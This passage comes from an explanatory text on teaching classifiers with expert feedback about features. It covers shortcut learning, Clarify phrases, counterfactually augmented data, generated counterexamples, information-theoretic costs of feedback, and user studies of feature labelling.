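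$$\max\big(L_{\text{match}},\ L_{\text{no match}}\big)$$

where each $L$ is the average loss on one part of the class. The model can no longer do well by getting only the larger part right.

In the user study, 26 people spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets. They had some programming experience but did not necessarily know anything about machine learning. The second dataset was CelebA, a collection of portraits in which blond men are rare. The model's task is to recognise blond hair. The table gives worst-group and average accuracy.

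| Feedback beyond the class labels | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| None, classes balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Phrase, mean of 26 non-experts | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Phrase, best non-expert | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group annotations, DFR | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
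| Group annotations, Group DRO | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

On CelebA, a few minutes of typing recovered most of the benefit of annotating every image. On Waterbirds, group annotations were clearly better, and the typical phrase raised worst-group accuracy by only 6 points while lowering average accuracy by 12. The comparison is also biased towards the phrases, because most people tried several and the study scored each person on the one with the highest worst-group accuracy, which nobody can identify without group annotations. With a larger version of CLIP, phrases gave almost no benefit on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 79.5% with labels alone, 81.8% with a phrase from one of the researchers, and 88.5% with Group DRO.

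Several participants pointed out that the CelebA model had trouble with darker and bleached shades of blond. The existing annotations, which recorded only whether the person was male, had missed this.

Lee, Lam and colleagues then used the program themselves on ImageNet, which had no group annotations for these problems. They found 31 subpopulations on which a standard model did badly, such as weasels in snow and bathtubs with a person in them. The model recognised sliding doors in buildings but misclassified every sliding door on a car. Retraining with the 31 phrases raised average accuracy on these subpopulations from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. The model still misclassified about seven in ten of the difficult images. Part of the gain may be chance, since the researchers measured it on the same images they had searched for failures.

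Bias-to-Text, a fully automatic method, generated keywords for the same classes. Accuracy on its subpopulations started higher, at 45.2%, and fell slightly to 44.3% after retraining on them. For the bighorn class, the researchers used the phrase "rocky hillside", while the method's top keyword was "goat", which describes the animal more than the circumstances in which the model fails.

Clarify can only use a phrase that CLIP can match to images. CLIP has limited coverage of medical scans, so it might incorrectly divide chest X-rays by "chest drain." For text, *UNMASK* (2026) avoids inexact matching by having a language model write each suspected shortcut both as a description and as a rule that a program can evaluate as true or false for any input.

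A more basic limitation is that Clarify adds no images and only uses the phrase to find counterexamples already in the training data. If every scan with an opacity has the usual tag, the phrase "reversed tag" matches nothing, and reweighting cannot help. The sentence is then useful only if the engineer can apply it another way, such as by deleting the tag or penalising the model for using it.

### When another shortcut takes over

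Suppose each scanner also leaves a faint, unnoticed mark at the border of the image. The mark is a third feature, $x_3$, that always equals the tag. Training from zero on the original labels now gives weights of about (0.11, 0.22, 0.22). The table shows the score of a patient with an opacity with no repair and after each of four repairs.

| Repair | Weights $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$ | Only the tag reversed | Only the mark reversed | Both reversed |
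|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.11, 0.22, 0.22) | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Delete the tag | (0.2, 0, 0.4) | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Add an edited image with only the tag reversed | (0.2, 0, 0.4) | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Add a real image with both reversed | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the tag and the mark | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only the tag is deleted, the model relies on the mark instead, and the error of −0.6 returns as soon as the scanners swap. Editing an image so that only the tag changes has the same effect, because the edited image covers only what the editor thought of. But an image from another hospital, where both the tag and the mark happen to be reversed, removes both shortcuts, even though the radiologist doesn't know about the mark. This is the best argument for using real counterexamples rather than naming shortcuts. It applies even more to cues that people can't see,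 such as the JPEG settings that Stojnić and colleagues studied.

In the column for a reversed mark, the model without any repair classifies the patient correctly, though narrowly, because the tag cancels out the misleading mark. Removing the tag makes the answer wrong. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named this pattern after the arcade game and found that many existing repairs, including ones designed to remove shortcuts, reduced reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another.

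The UrbanCars dataset is designed to study models that can learn more than one shortcut. The model must tell city cars from country cars, and each picture also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, and both mismatch it in only 0.25%. An engineer who knows about the backgrounds could give more weight to the 5% of pictures where the background doesn't match, but the object still matches in 95% of those, so the extra weight does nothing to discourage the model from using the object.

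Li and colleagues also discovered an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, so models treat a watermark as evidence of a carton. Adding a watermark to every test photograph lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. A version trained on restyled pictures, meant to stop a model from relying on texture, lost less accuracy overall, but the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary version. CLIP, despite its far more varied training data, still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons.

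In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) worked out when a partial repair backfires. For a linear classifier trained on data without noise, each feature's strength is the square of its size, so the opacity has strength 1 and the tag and the mark have strength 4 each. The classifier is right about a patient if the sum is positive when we add the strengths of the opacity and the shortcuts that agree with the right answer, then subtract the strengths of the shortcuts that disagree. When only the mark disagrees, the sum is 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, and removing the tag lowers it to 1 − 4 = −3, which makes the classifier wrong. When both disagree, removing the tag raises the sum from −7 to −3, so the classifier is still wrong. In this model, each repair can harm particular groups but never lowers accuracy on the worst one.

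Under the same rule, a partial repair is enough only if the relevant feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. If the mark had been 0.5 or −0.5, with a strength of 0.25, deleting the tag alone would have worked. An engineer who can't remove every shortcut should therefore start with the strongest. In Alavi's simulations, the rule correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. But when only half of the training examples were edited, only 35% of the predicted declines occurred, because the model still relied partly on the shortcuts that the edits were supposed to remove.

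### Editing the answer instead of the shortcut

An editor doesn't have to list the shortcuts if she changes the feature that matters and leaves everything else alone. She only needs to know what an opacity looks like. If she erases the opacity from an image and changes the label to −1, the features are (−1, 2, 2), and the new equation is $-w_1 + 2w_2 + 2w_3 = -1$. Reversing the signs gives the same equation as the image from another hospital, so the edit removes the model's reliance on both the tag and the mark.

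In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. A worker might replace "captivating" with "mind numbing", or change a rating from 3 stars to 8. Workers had no reason to edit genre words like "romantic" and "horror", which had helped classifiers predict whether a review was positive. Across the original and edited reviews together, these words appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews, so they no longer helped with the prediction.

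The table shows accuracy on revised reviews that the models had not seen, for two simple word-based classifiers and BERT.

| Training reviews | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 48.2% | 54.3% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions | 91.2% | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 42.8% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 48.4% | 76.2% | 93.9% |

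The last row shows that counterexamples can lose their effect in a large dataset. Naive Bayes scored 91.2% with the 1,700 revisions in a small dataset, but below chance when the same revisions made up only a twelfth of the data. BERT's score fell only slightly, perhaps because its earlier training on other text had already weakened the spurious associations.

These scores partly reflect models' ability to recognise the editors' habits, since BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Tests on other kinds of text are more convincing. Training on the mixture instead of the same number of original reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets. It lowered BERT's accuracy on original film reviews by 1.7 points.

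Joshi and He (2021) showed in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that this kind of editing can also teach a model to ignore genuine signs. Suppose that pneumonia has two genuine signs and the editor removes only one before changing the label. The other sign now appears with both labels, just as the tag does, so the model learns to ignore it. Joshi and He proved for a simple linear model that if the edited features carry too little of the genuine signal (less than about 77% in their standard case), the edits make the model worse than it would be without them.

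The same problem appeared in natural language inference. A model trained only on edits that inserted words reached 79.3% accuracy on other insertions but 55.0% on examples where the edit added or removed a negation. A model trained on the same number of unedited examples reached 69.3% on the negation examples. Using more types of edit improved accuracy on text from other sources, even when the total number of examples stayed the same. But beyond about 2,000 examples, training on unedited data worked better than training on edited data.

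The editors also introduced a shortcut by often adding "not" to make one sentence contradict another, which made negation words predict contradiction even more strongly than before. On test sentences that contained a negation without contradicting anything, accuracy fell from 63.3% with unedited training data to 55.7% with edits. Freer rewriting may help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger changes to reviews, and in some settings the rewritten reviews were more useful for training than people's minimal edits.

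### Generating counterexamples from the model's mistakes

People can rewrite a film review in about five minutes, but few can edit a microscope image by hand. So *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* uses a program to edit the images and a person, called the teacher, to judge the edits. The program alters an image until the classifier's prediction changes. If the alteration changed the feature that matters, the teacher accepts the new prediction as the label. If it changed something else, the image keeps its old label and becomes a counterexample to whatever shortcut the classifier was using. The classifier then trains on the altered images, and the cycle repeats.

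In the opacity example, the easiest way to change the model's answer is to alter the tag and the mark, because they have the largest weights. The radiologist would see that the opacity was still there and keep the positive label, which would correct both shortcuts without her having to name either.

In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) developed the method for a toxicology problem. Laboratories count follicles in rat ovaries and have to distinguish "primordial" from "growing" ones by their layers of cells. Heat maps of a trained model didn't reveal what it was using, because a heat map can show which region a model relies on but not which property of that region it uses. When a program altered the images to change a classifier's answers, however, the follicles became larger or smaller, so the classifier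 was relying on size. After a person had made three rounds of 100 judgements, the alterations changed the cell layers instead.

That evidence was only visual. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) measured the average accuracy over four groups, defined by class and by whether the shortcut was present. The comparison here is with DFR, which received perfect group annotations.

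| Task and shortcut | Labels only | DFR | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| Follicle type; size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 83.9% |

Generated counterexamples performed best on four of the five tasks. On the cancer images, a method that penalises the network's internal reliance on the shortcut did better, at 81.3%. Generated counterexamples beat DFR slightly for blond hair and by a very large margin for the two artificial shortcuts. DFR can only reweight the few counterexamples it has, whereas the generator makes new ones. The generator also worked when the shortcut matched the label in every training image, a case where DFR can't run.

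Most of these results used an *oracle* teacher, a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Anyone who had such data would simply train on it, so the table shows what the method can do with a nearly ideal teacher. To see how much the teacher matters, Bender and colleagues compared four of them on the squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6 and one round of feedback:

- The oracle gave the largest improvement.
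- A person who accepted or rejected each altered image also improved the model.
- So did a program with a mask of the relevant region, which accepted an image if more of the change fell inside the region than outside it.
- A teacher that accepted images at random reduced the model to chance, which for two classes is 50%.

The comparison with the random teacher shows that extra images alone do not explain the improvement. In the 2023 paper, Bender and colleagues had likewise found that an oracle and a person gave similar results on portraits, this time with a shortcut that matched the label in every training image.

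The image generator matters as much as the teacher. Accuracy on the cancer images rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with the generator that Bender and colleagues chose, but three older generators left it unchanged or lowered it, in one case to 48.4%. The researchers decided when to stop based on the share of altered images that the teacher accepts. In the 2023 experiments, this share rose with true accuracy, while accuracy on the held-out images fell.

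Programs can also do the checking, but their errors can seriously harm the classifier. Suppose a program that should only reverse the tag on a positive image also erases the opacity, and a checker approves the result as still positive. If the unnoticed mark is intact, it is now the only feature that agrees with every label, so a classifier that fits all its training data has to depend on the mark alone. In one of Alavi's noise-free simulations, one such mistake among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero.

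Noisy data are more forgiving. If the relevant feature matches the label with probability $p$ and one remaining shortcut matches it with probability $\rho$, the share of bad edits has to stay below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \rho}{2p - 1}$$

With $p = 0.95$, the limit is 5.6% for a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, 16.7% for one that is right 80% of the time, and 50% if no shortcut remains. A checker that is good enough when the engineer has found every shortcut may therefore be far too careless when one is still hidden, and the engineer usually can't tell whether one is.

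## How much each kind of feedback costs and teaches

Labelling a counterexample and naming the scanner tag led to the same model in the opacity example. An expert who could do either would want to know which teaches the model more for the time it takes.

### Counting bits

Information theory measures what an answer teaches in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so it halves the number of possibilities. A label with two options therefore carries at most 1 bit. Now suppose that 10 features out of 1,000 matter, and that every set of 10 is equally likely beforehand. The number of such sets is

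$$\binom{1000}{10} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{23}$$

and the base-2 logarithm of this number is about 78, so an expert who names the right set supplies 78 bits. A learner would need at least 78 labels to get as much information, and usually more, because labels are partly predictable. If only 5% of scans show pneumonia, a label carries 0.29 bits on average.

This argument depends on the expert being right and able to express the features in a form the program recognises. If only six of her ten features are correct, and the learner is told this but not which six, her list carries about 35 bits instead of 78. The list also doesn't specify how to combine the features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and the learner still needs labels or further statements to find out which combinations should get a positive answer.

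The 78 bits also depend on how much the expert was free to say, which is separate from the level of her feedback. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that has to find a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $n$ options for each step. Its measure of difficulty is roughly the number of attempts the learner may need before the feedback determines the solution. The table omits constant factors.

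| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty | With 10 options and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | $n^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $nL$ | 50 |
| The right version of that step | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 |

All four kinds of feedback are instance-level because each concerns a single attempt. A model can learn far more from a corrected answer than from a verdict of right or wrong, so limiting instance-level feedback to yes-or-no labels puts it at a disadvantage in comparisons with domain-level feedback.

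### Alternating questions about documents and words

The expert in the counting argument volunteers ten features. The program that Raghavan and colleagues built asks about features one at a time, and "Is this word relevant?" is another yes-or-no question worth at most 1 bit. Its advantage is speed. Their eight participants took 2.82 seconds on average to judge a word or phrase and 14.31 seconds to judge a document. Even so, judging 1,000 features would take 47 minutes, long enough to label 197 documents, so the program has to choose its questions well. It starts with two labelled documents and then works in rounds:

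1. It looks at 500 random unlabelled documents, picks the one that its classifier is least sure about, and asks the person for the category.
2. It retrains the classifier and ranks words and phrases by how well they separate the categories. For this ranking it uses the labelled documents and the five unlabelled ones that it most confidently places in the category.
3. It shows the person the top ten features, and the person marks the relevant ones.
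4. It multiplies the values of the marked features by ten.

The last step makes the classifier rely more on the marked features, just as larger numbers gave the scanner tag more influence in the opacity example.

Raghavan and colleagues first estimated the most that feature feedback could help by replacing the person with an *oracle*, a program that ranked features using the labels of the whole collection. They measured performance with F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most documents in a category and raises few false alarms. With seven labelled documents, the oracle's choice of features raised average F1 from 0.36 to 0.48 on ten topics of Reuters news and from 0.07 to 0.22 on 20 newsgroups. Most of the benefit came from a better classifier rather than from better choices of documents to label.

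People came reasonably close to the oracle. They recognised 65% of its top 20 features, and 58% of the features they marked were in that top 20. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents found only 38% of the top 20. One participant had trouble telling stories about company earnings from stories about acquisitions, but still found 14 of the 20 best features for earnings.

Raghavan and colleagues then replayed the participants' answers in simulated training sessions. The table shows F1 with and without feature questions.

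| Task | 7 documents | 7 documents and features | 22 documents | 22 documents and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Feature questions helped in every row, but the table leaves out the time they take to answer. By the seventh document, the program has asked about up to 50 features. At 2.82 seconds each, these take longer than labelling the seven documents, and the total is about 241 seconds. Labelling 22 documents with no feature questions takes 315 seconds and gives a higher score on four of the five tasks. The two kinds of question may therefore have been about equally useful per minute, except for Hurricane Mitch, where the word "Mitch" is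 decisive because it appears in 42% of the documents on that topic and in none of those about Hurricane George.

This estimate probably makes feature feedback look worse than it is. Participants judged features one at a time and without context, and Raghavan and colleagues expected that judging them from a list would be quicker. The program could also stop asking about features early, because on Hurricane Mitch these questions brought little benefit after ten rounds. Druck and colleagues, who did compare equal amounts of time, found a clearer advantage for feedback on words.

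### Labels and words on the same emails

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) compared the two levels in two experiments with 180 crowdworkers each. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email into messages about hockey or baseball. Each read the same 20 emails with a model's predictions. One group gave no feedback, another confirmed or corrected each prediction, and a third gave the three most useful words for each email and the class those words indicated. Half of each group also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words that had most influenced the model.

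| Model | Accuracy before | After instance-level feedback | After feature-level feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 16 emails | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Trained on 200 emails | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Feature feedback did better both times, but it collected three words per email where label feedback collected one label, so the comparison is between 60 answers and 20. The words also came with a class, so participants who gave them had in effect labelled the email too. Choosing three words presumably takes longer than confirming a prediction. The average session length, about 23 minutes across all groups, doesn't show which kind of feedback taught the model more per minute.

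The researchers applied the feedback only after the sessions, and they told participants that the model wouldn't change while they worked. This kept any real improvement from affecting people's impressions, but it also meant that nobody could react to an updated model. Unlike Raghavan and colleagues' program, theirs couldn't choose the examples it would learn most from. Because everyone labelled the same 20 emails, the accuracy after instance-level feedback also depends on that selection, and a different 20 might have narrowed or widened the gap.

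The gap between the two kinds of feedback shrank from 2.6 percentage points with the weaker model to 0.7 with the stronger one, but it hardly changed as a share of the errors left to fix. Feature feedback removed 41% of the weaker model's errors and labels removed 30%, compared with 25% and 12.5% for the stronger model. Feature feedback therefore still helped the stronger model more than labels did, but there was little room for either to improve it.

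People's impressions followed a different pattern. With the weaker model, both kinds of feedback reduced frustration and increased trust, while explanations increased frustration and reduced trust because they exposed the model's bad reasons. With the stronger model, among participants who saw no explanation, those who had to supply words trusted the model less than those who gave no feedback.

In both experiments, people who gave words as feedback expected more improvement than people who gave no feedback. Giving labels did not clearly raise expectations, and some participants complained that labels gave the model no reason for its mistake. People's expectations poorly predicted what the model could learn. In the first experiment, 53% of those who had given no feedback still thought the model would now correctly classify an email it had misclassified before. Some believed that such programs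 improve just by running.

### Explaining a mistake by comparison

In the experiments so far, people gave reasons whether or not the model needed them. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a protocol in which the teacher gives a reason only after a mistake. The learner predicts a class for a new example and points to an earlier example of that class as similar. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right class and names one feature that separates the two examples.

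They ran it on a collection of 101 animals, each described by 21 yes-or-no features, using a program as the teacher. The first animal was a frog, so "amphibian" became the default answer. The table shows five of the 14 mistakes that followed.

| Animal | Learner's answer | Teacher's correction | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Amphibian, like the frog | Other: no backbone | New rule: no backbone means "other" |
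| Herring | Amphibian, like the frog | Fish: no legs | New rule: no legs means fish |
| Sea snake | Fish, like the herring | Reptile: no fins | No legs *and fins* means fish |
| Sea snake, again | Amphibian, like the frog | Reptile: has a tail | New rule: a tail means reptile |
| Newt | Reptile, like the sea snake | Amphibian: has legs | A tail *and no legs* means reptile |

If an animal matches no rule, the learner gives the default answer and adds a new rule if that answer is wrong. If an animal matches a rule that gives the wrong class, the learner uses the teacher's feature to narrow that rule. After 14 mistakes, the learner had eight rules and classified all the animals correctly.

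The number of mistakes has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of features. Suppose the animals fall into $m$ groups, such as land reptiles and bony fish. Animals in the same group belong to the same class, and a single feature separates any two groups from different classes. The teacher's features always hold for the whole group that a rule started from, so the rule keeps covering that group. The learner never creates a second rule for the same group, which means it has at most $m$ rules. Each time it narrows a rule, it permanently excludes at least one other group, so no rule has more than $m$ features. Every mistake adds exactly one feature to the rules, so the learner makes at most $m^2$ mistakes, or 81 with nine groups.

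Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that, in general, no algorithm can improve on a limit of order $m^2$ mistakes for $m$ groups. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues showed that if the teacher reuses features, naming only $f$ different ones, the limit is also $fm$ mistakes. For 100 groups and five features, this lowers the limit from 10,000 mistakes to 500.

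*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an extreme example of how much more feature feedback can teach than labels alone. Each example is an endless string of 0s and 1s, and the right answer is the digit at one unknown position. The learner keeps answering 0 and pointing to the string of all 0s. At its first mistake, the teacher names the position where the new string has the decisive 1, and the learner never errs again. With labels alone, an adversary who picks the strings can force a mistake in every round. This contrast depends on having infinitely many positions. With 1,000 positions, a learner that always sides with the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most nine mistakes from labels alone, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

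#### Teachers who make errors

Real teachers make errors, and some animals, like the platypus, are exceptions to simple rules. The learner could treat each exception as another group, but Dasgupta and Sabato showed that this can turn a single group with a few exceptions into more groups than there are features. The limit on mistakes would then depend on the number of features again.

*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* solves this by deleting any rule that reaches $m$ features. A rule built on correct feedback never gets that long, because it has at most $m-1$ other groups to shut out. With $k$ exceptions, the learner makes at most

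$$m(m-1) + mk$$

mistakes. For nine groups, the limit is 72 without exceptions and 117 with five, so one bad answer can cost nine mistakes. If every group has its own class, another algorithm makes at most $2m(m-1) + 6k$ mistakes on average. It pays a fixed price of six per exception, which is a better deal when there are many groups and many exceptions.

Bar Oz and colleagues extended the analysis to teachers who don't think in groups. Let $d$ be the number of mistakes that the best algorithm can guarantee when the teacher makes no errors. If the teacher makes $k$ errors, a learner that restarts whenever it exceeds $d$ mistakes makes at most $(k+1)d + k$ mistakes. For some teachers, no algorithm does much better, so each error can add about $d$ mistakes. In label-only learning, by contrast, the best algorithms make about $k$ mistakes plus a number that grows only with the square root of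 $k$, so each further error eventually adds little more than one mistake.

Explanations can therefore make learning much faster with a reliable teacher but more fragile with an unreliable one. The worst case is contrived, since it uses teachers whose explanations reveal nothing until the learner has collected $d$ of them about the same example. A single mislabelled example can then waste all $d$ explanations.

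These limits also cover only the learner's mistakes, not the teacher's work. A NIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) objected that the method seems to shift the entire effort of building the model to the user. That fairly describes the animal experiment, in which the teacher supplied every feature in the final rules and the learner only arranged them. The objection matters less when the teacher can spot a difference at a glance, such as a zebra's stripes, than when finding one takes research.

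### When domain-level feedback loses its advantage

A list of relevant features helps most when the learner has very little training data. In Raghavan and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained on 1,000 documents did better with all the features than with a selected subset. With that much data, the classifier could find the useful words itself, and the subset left out some that helped a little.

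Earlier training on other text can substitute for labelled data. When Katakkar and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on film reviews, adding people's highlights raised its accuracy on Yelp reviews from 55.7% to 74.8%. The pretrained model BERT scored 86.8% on the Yelp reviews without highlights and between 85.7% and 91.6% with them, depending on the method. A model pretrained on a lot of text has presumably already learned, to some extent, that "horrible" is a negative word, so highlighting it adds less information.

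The saving in labels shrinks with more data, but a statement that rules out a shortcut stays useful for as long as the shortcut matches the labels, as the scanner tag did.

The advantage also shrinks when the experts know less. Raghavan and colleagues' participants rated their own expertise at 2.4 out of 5 on average, and those who knew little about a topic found it very hard to judge features. People can often work out a document's subject by reading it, even if they don't know beforehand which words will indicate it. One participant recognised the abbreviation "ct" only when she read the documents, after she had failed to mark it as relevant. The program was designed to ask about words and documents together, which would have given her a chance to learn the abbreviation before judging it.

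Finally, an expert can't list features that have no names. In *Learning with feature feedback*, Poulis and Dasgupta (2017) describe a person who highlights "filibuster" in an article about politics. The word is a good but rare sign of the topic, so the person probably means something broader. In a photograph, a click on a robin's breast could refer to its colour or to some larger part of the bird.

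One solution is to have a program sort words into topics beforehand and treat each highlighted word as a vote for the topics it belongs to in that document. The number of documents a person must annotate then grows roughly in proportion to the number of topics that predict a label, and only logarithmically with the total number of topics. This keeps much of the reduction in annotation expected from the counting argument, without requiring the person to name a topic. But it works only if the program's topics include the distinction the person had in mind, and if the person's highlighted words don't repeatedly favor the same wrong topic.

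## Errors and ambiguity in what experts say about features

Many expert statements about features are less precise than a list of the relevant ones. For example, the radiologist might tell the engineer about the scanner tag, "This factor usually has limited importance." Her statement applies to every image, but models that behave very differently are all consistent with it.

### What a vague sentence leaves undecided

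The radiologist hasn't said how limited the tag's importance should be. Each model in the table fits all the original labels and gives the tag limited importance in some reasonable sense.

| What "limited" could mean | Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Opacity patient's score after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The tag has a smaller weight than the opacity | (0.4, 0.3) | −0.2 |
| The tag supplies less of the score than the opacity | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 |
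| The tag supplies at most a tenth of the score | (0.9, 0.05) | 0.8 |
| The tag has no influence | (1, 0) | 1 |

The model with weights (0.4, 0.3) satisfies the instruction but is still wrong about every patient after the scanner swap, because the tag's larger values more than make up for its smaller weight.

"Usually" doesn't specify which cases are the exceptions. The radiologist could mean that the tag should have a small influence on every image, or that it should have no influence on nine images in ten but decide the tenth, perhaps because the opacity there is faint. A penalty on the tag's weight produces a small influence on every image either way.

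"This factor" might mean only the tag, or it might mean everything that reveals the scanner, including the faint mark at the border of the image. It is also unclear from the sentence whether a model that relies less on the tag should rely more on the opacity or on the mark.

Real feedback is often this vague. Ghai (2023), in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, had crowdworkers teach a model to predict whether someone earns more than $80,000 a year. Twelve of them saw a bar chart of the feature weights behind each prediction and could comment on it. They left 258 comments on 480 predictions, and 45% of the comments contained too little information to use. In 81 of the other 142, the workers asked for a change in a weight, such as "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". In another 28, they asked for a feature to be dropped, added or reversed in direction.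 Ten comments were about combinations of features, such as "hours per week not so important in farming, fishing".

Most of these comments gave a direction but no amount, and the typical comment mentioned only one feature. Some participants kept commenting on the same weight across predictions, which suggests they had an acceptable range in mind but could express it only by reacting to what they saw.

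A few comments are more seriously ambiguous. One participant was "not sure why females would be rated negatively". This could mean that sex doesn't predict income, or that a model shouldn't use it even if it does. An engineer can use data to check the first claim but not the second, which is about fairness.

### Feature choices that didn't improve the model

The feedback "this word is irrelevant" is much more definite than "somewhat less", but it can be wrong. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied how people make such judgements and whether the judgements help.

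In their decision study, Wu and colleagues asked 100 crowdworkers whether each of 56 words would help a program tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each word, the workers saw ten snippets from reviews and two scores, supposedly the program's performance with and without the word. The researchers had invented the scores so that they could vary them independently of the word's meaning. For "amazing", the invented scores were 52 with the word and 94 without it. Both the scores and the word's emotional strength influenced people's judgments, but emotional strength mattered about three times as much.

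In the impact study, each of 25 researchers and students with some training in machine learning received a real model. It was a *random forest*, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on 400 reviews with about 6,460 words and phrases as features. The program asked each participant about the 56 features that seemed most informative. When the participant called a feature irrelevant, the program deleted it and retrained the model. It changed nothing for features called relevant. Participants saw scores from a *development set* of 100 other reviews. Wu and colleagues kept a separate test set of 2,500 reviews that the participants never used.

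On average, participants deleted 28 of the 56 features. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test set. The researchers found that the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). However, they report a standard deviation of only 0.019 across the 25 participants, which would ordinarily make an average fall of 0.011 significant, so the deletions may have made the model worse.

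The participants' screens gave the opposite impression, probably because of noise. Keeping or deleting a single feature appeared to change the score by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, which is implausibly large for one feature among thousands and about as large as the whole gain on the development set after 56 decisions. Anyone who follows such scores is partly selecting choices that happen to work on 100 particular reviews. Even for participants whose models ended up better on the test set, performance went up and down along the way, and Wu and colleagues couldn't find any choices that explained the successes.

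They then simulated users in a much larger experiment of 97,200 runs. The simulated users followed the emotional strength of words, the scores, or a mixture fitted to the practitioners' decisions. These users deleted features, replaced single words with longer phrases, or tried to repair particular misclassified documents. The runs covered film reviews, tweets and spam emails, three learning algorithms, and several strengths of regularisation. None of the three ways of deciding or three ways of editing had a significant average effect. Feature selection helped slightly on film reviews and hurt on tweets and spam.

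### Why the results with little data were better

The amount of data explains part of the contrast with Raghavan and colleagues, who found clear benefits from feature feedback with at most 50 labelled documents. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, feature selection improved the average model when 500 documents were available for training and development, had no significant effect with 1,000, and made the model worse with 5,000. As in Raghavan and colleagues' experiments, people's judgements help less once the learner has enough data to find the useful words itself.

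But scarce data can't be the whole explanation. In a pilot simulation with five training documents, deleting features helped on average, but the models were still about as accurate as guessing. Raghavan and colleagues' program also boosted the words people approved, and other systems attach a class to each word. In the impact study, the program acted only on rejections, so a participant's correct approval of "awful" had no effect on the model. Wu and colleagues therefore tested whether people can improve a model by deleting some of its most informative features, which is a much harder way to help.

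Both sets of results also come from ordinary held-out tests, which don't measure the benefit of deleting a shortcut. Wu and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence against tuning features by hand to raise ordinary accuracy, but it provides little evidence about whether an expert should remove a feature because it will mislead the model in another hospital.

### How users' features compare with ideal ones

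Das, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, tested feedback that attaches a class to each word. They recruited 43 people with no background in machine learning and gave each 24 newsgroup posts about computers, things for sale, medicine or outer space. The participants had twelve minutes to highlight any text that would help a program classify future posts. For comparison, an oracle with access to all the labels picked features by *information gain*, a measure of how much a feature reveals about the class.

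The participants' features averaged an information gain of 0.035, compared with 0.078 for the oracle's. The three main methods that learned only from labelled posts and feature labels all improved significantly with the participants' full set of features. Macro-F1 was up to about 10 points higher with the oracle's features. Studies that use an oracle instead of people can therefore greatly overstate what users will achieve.

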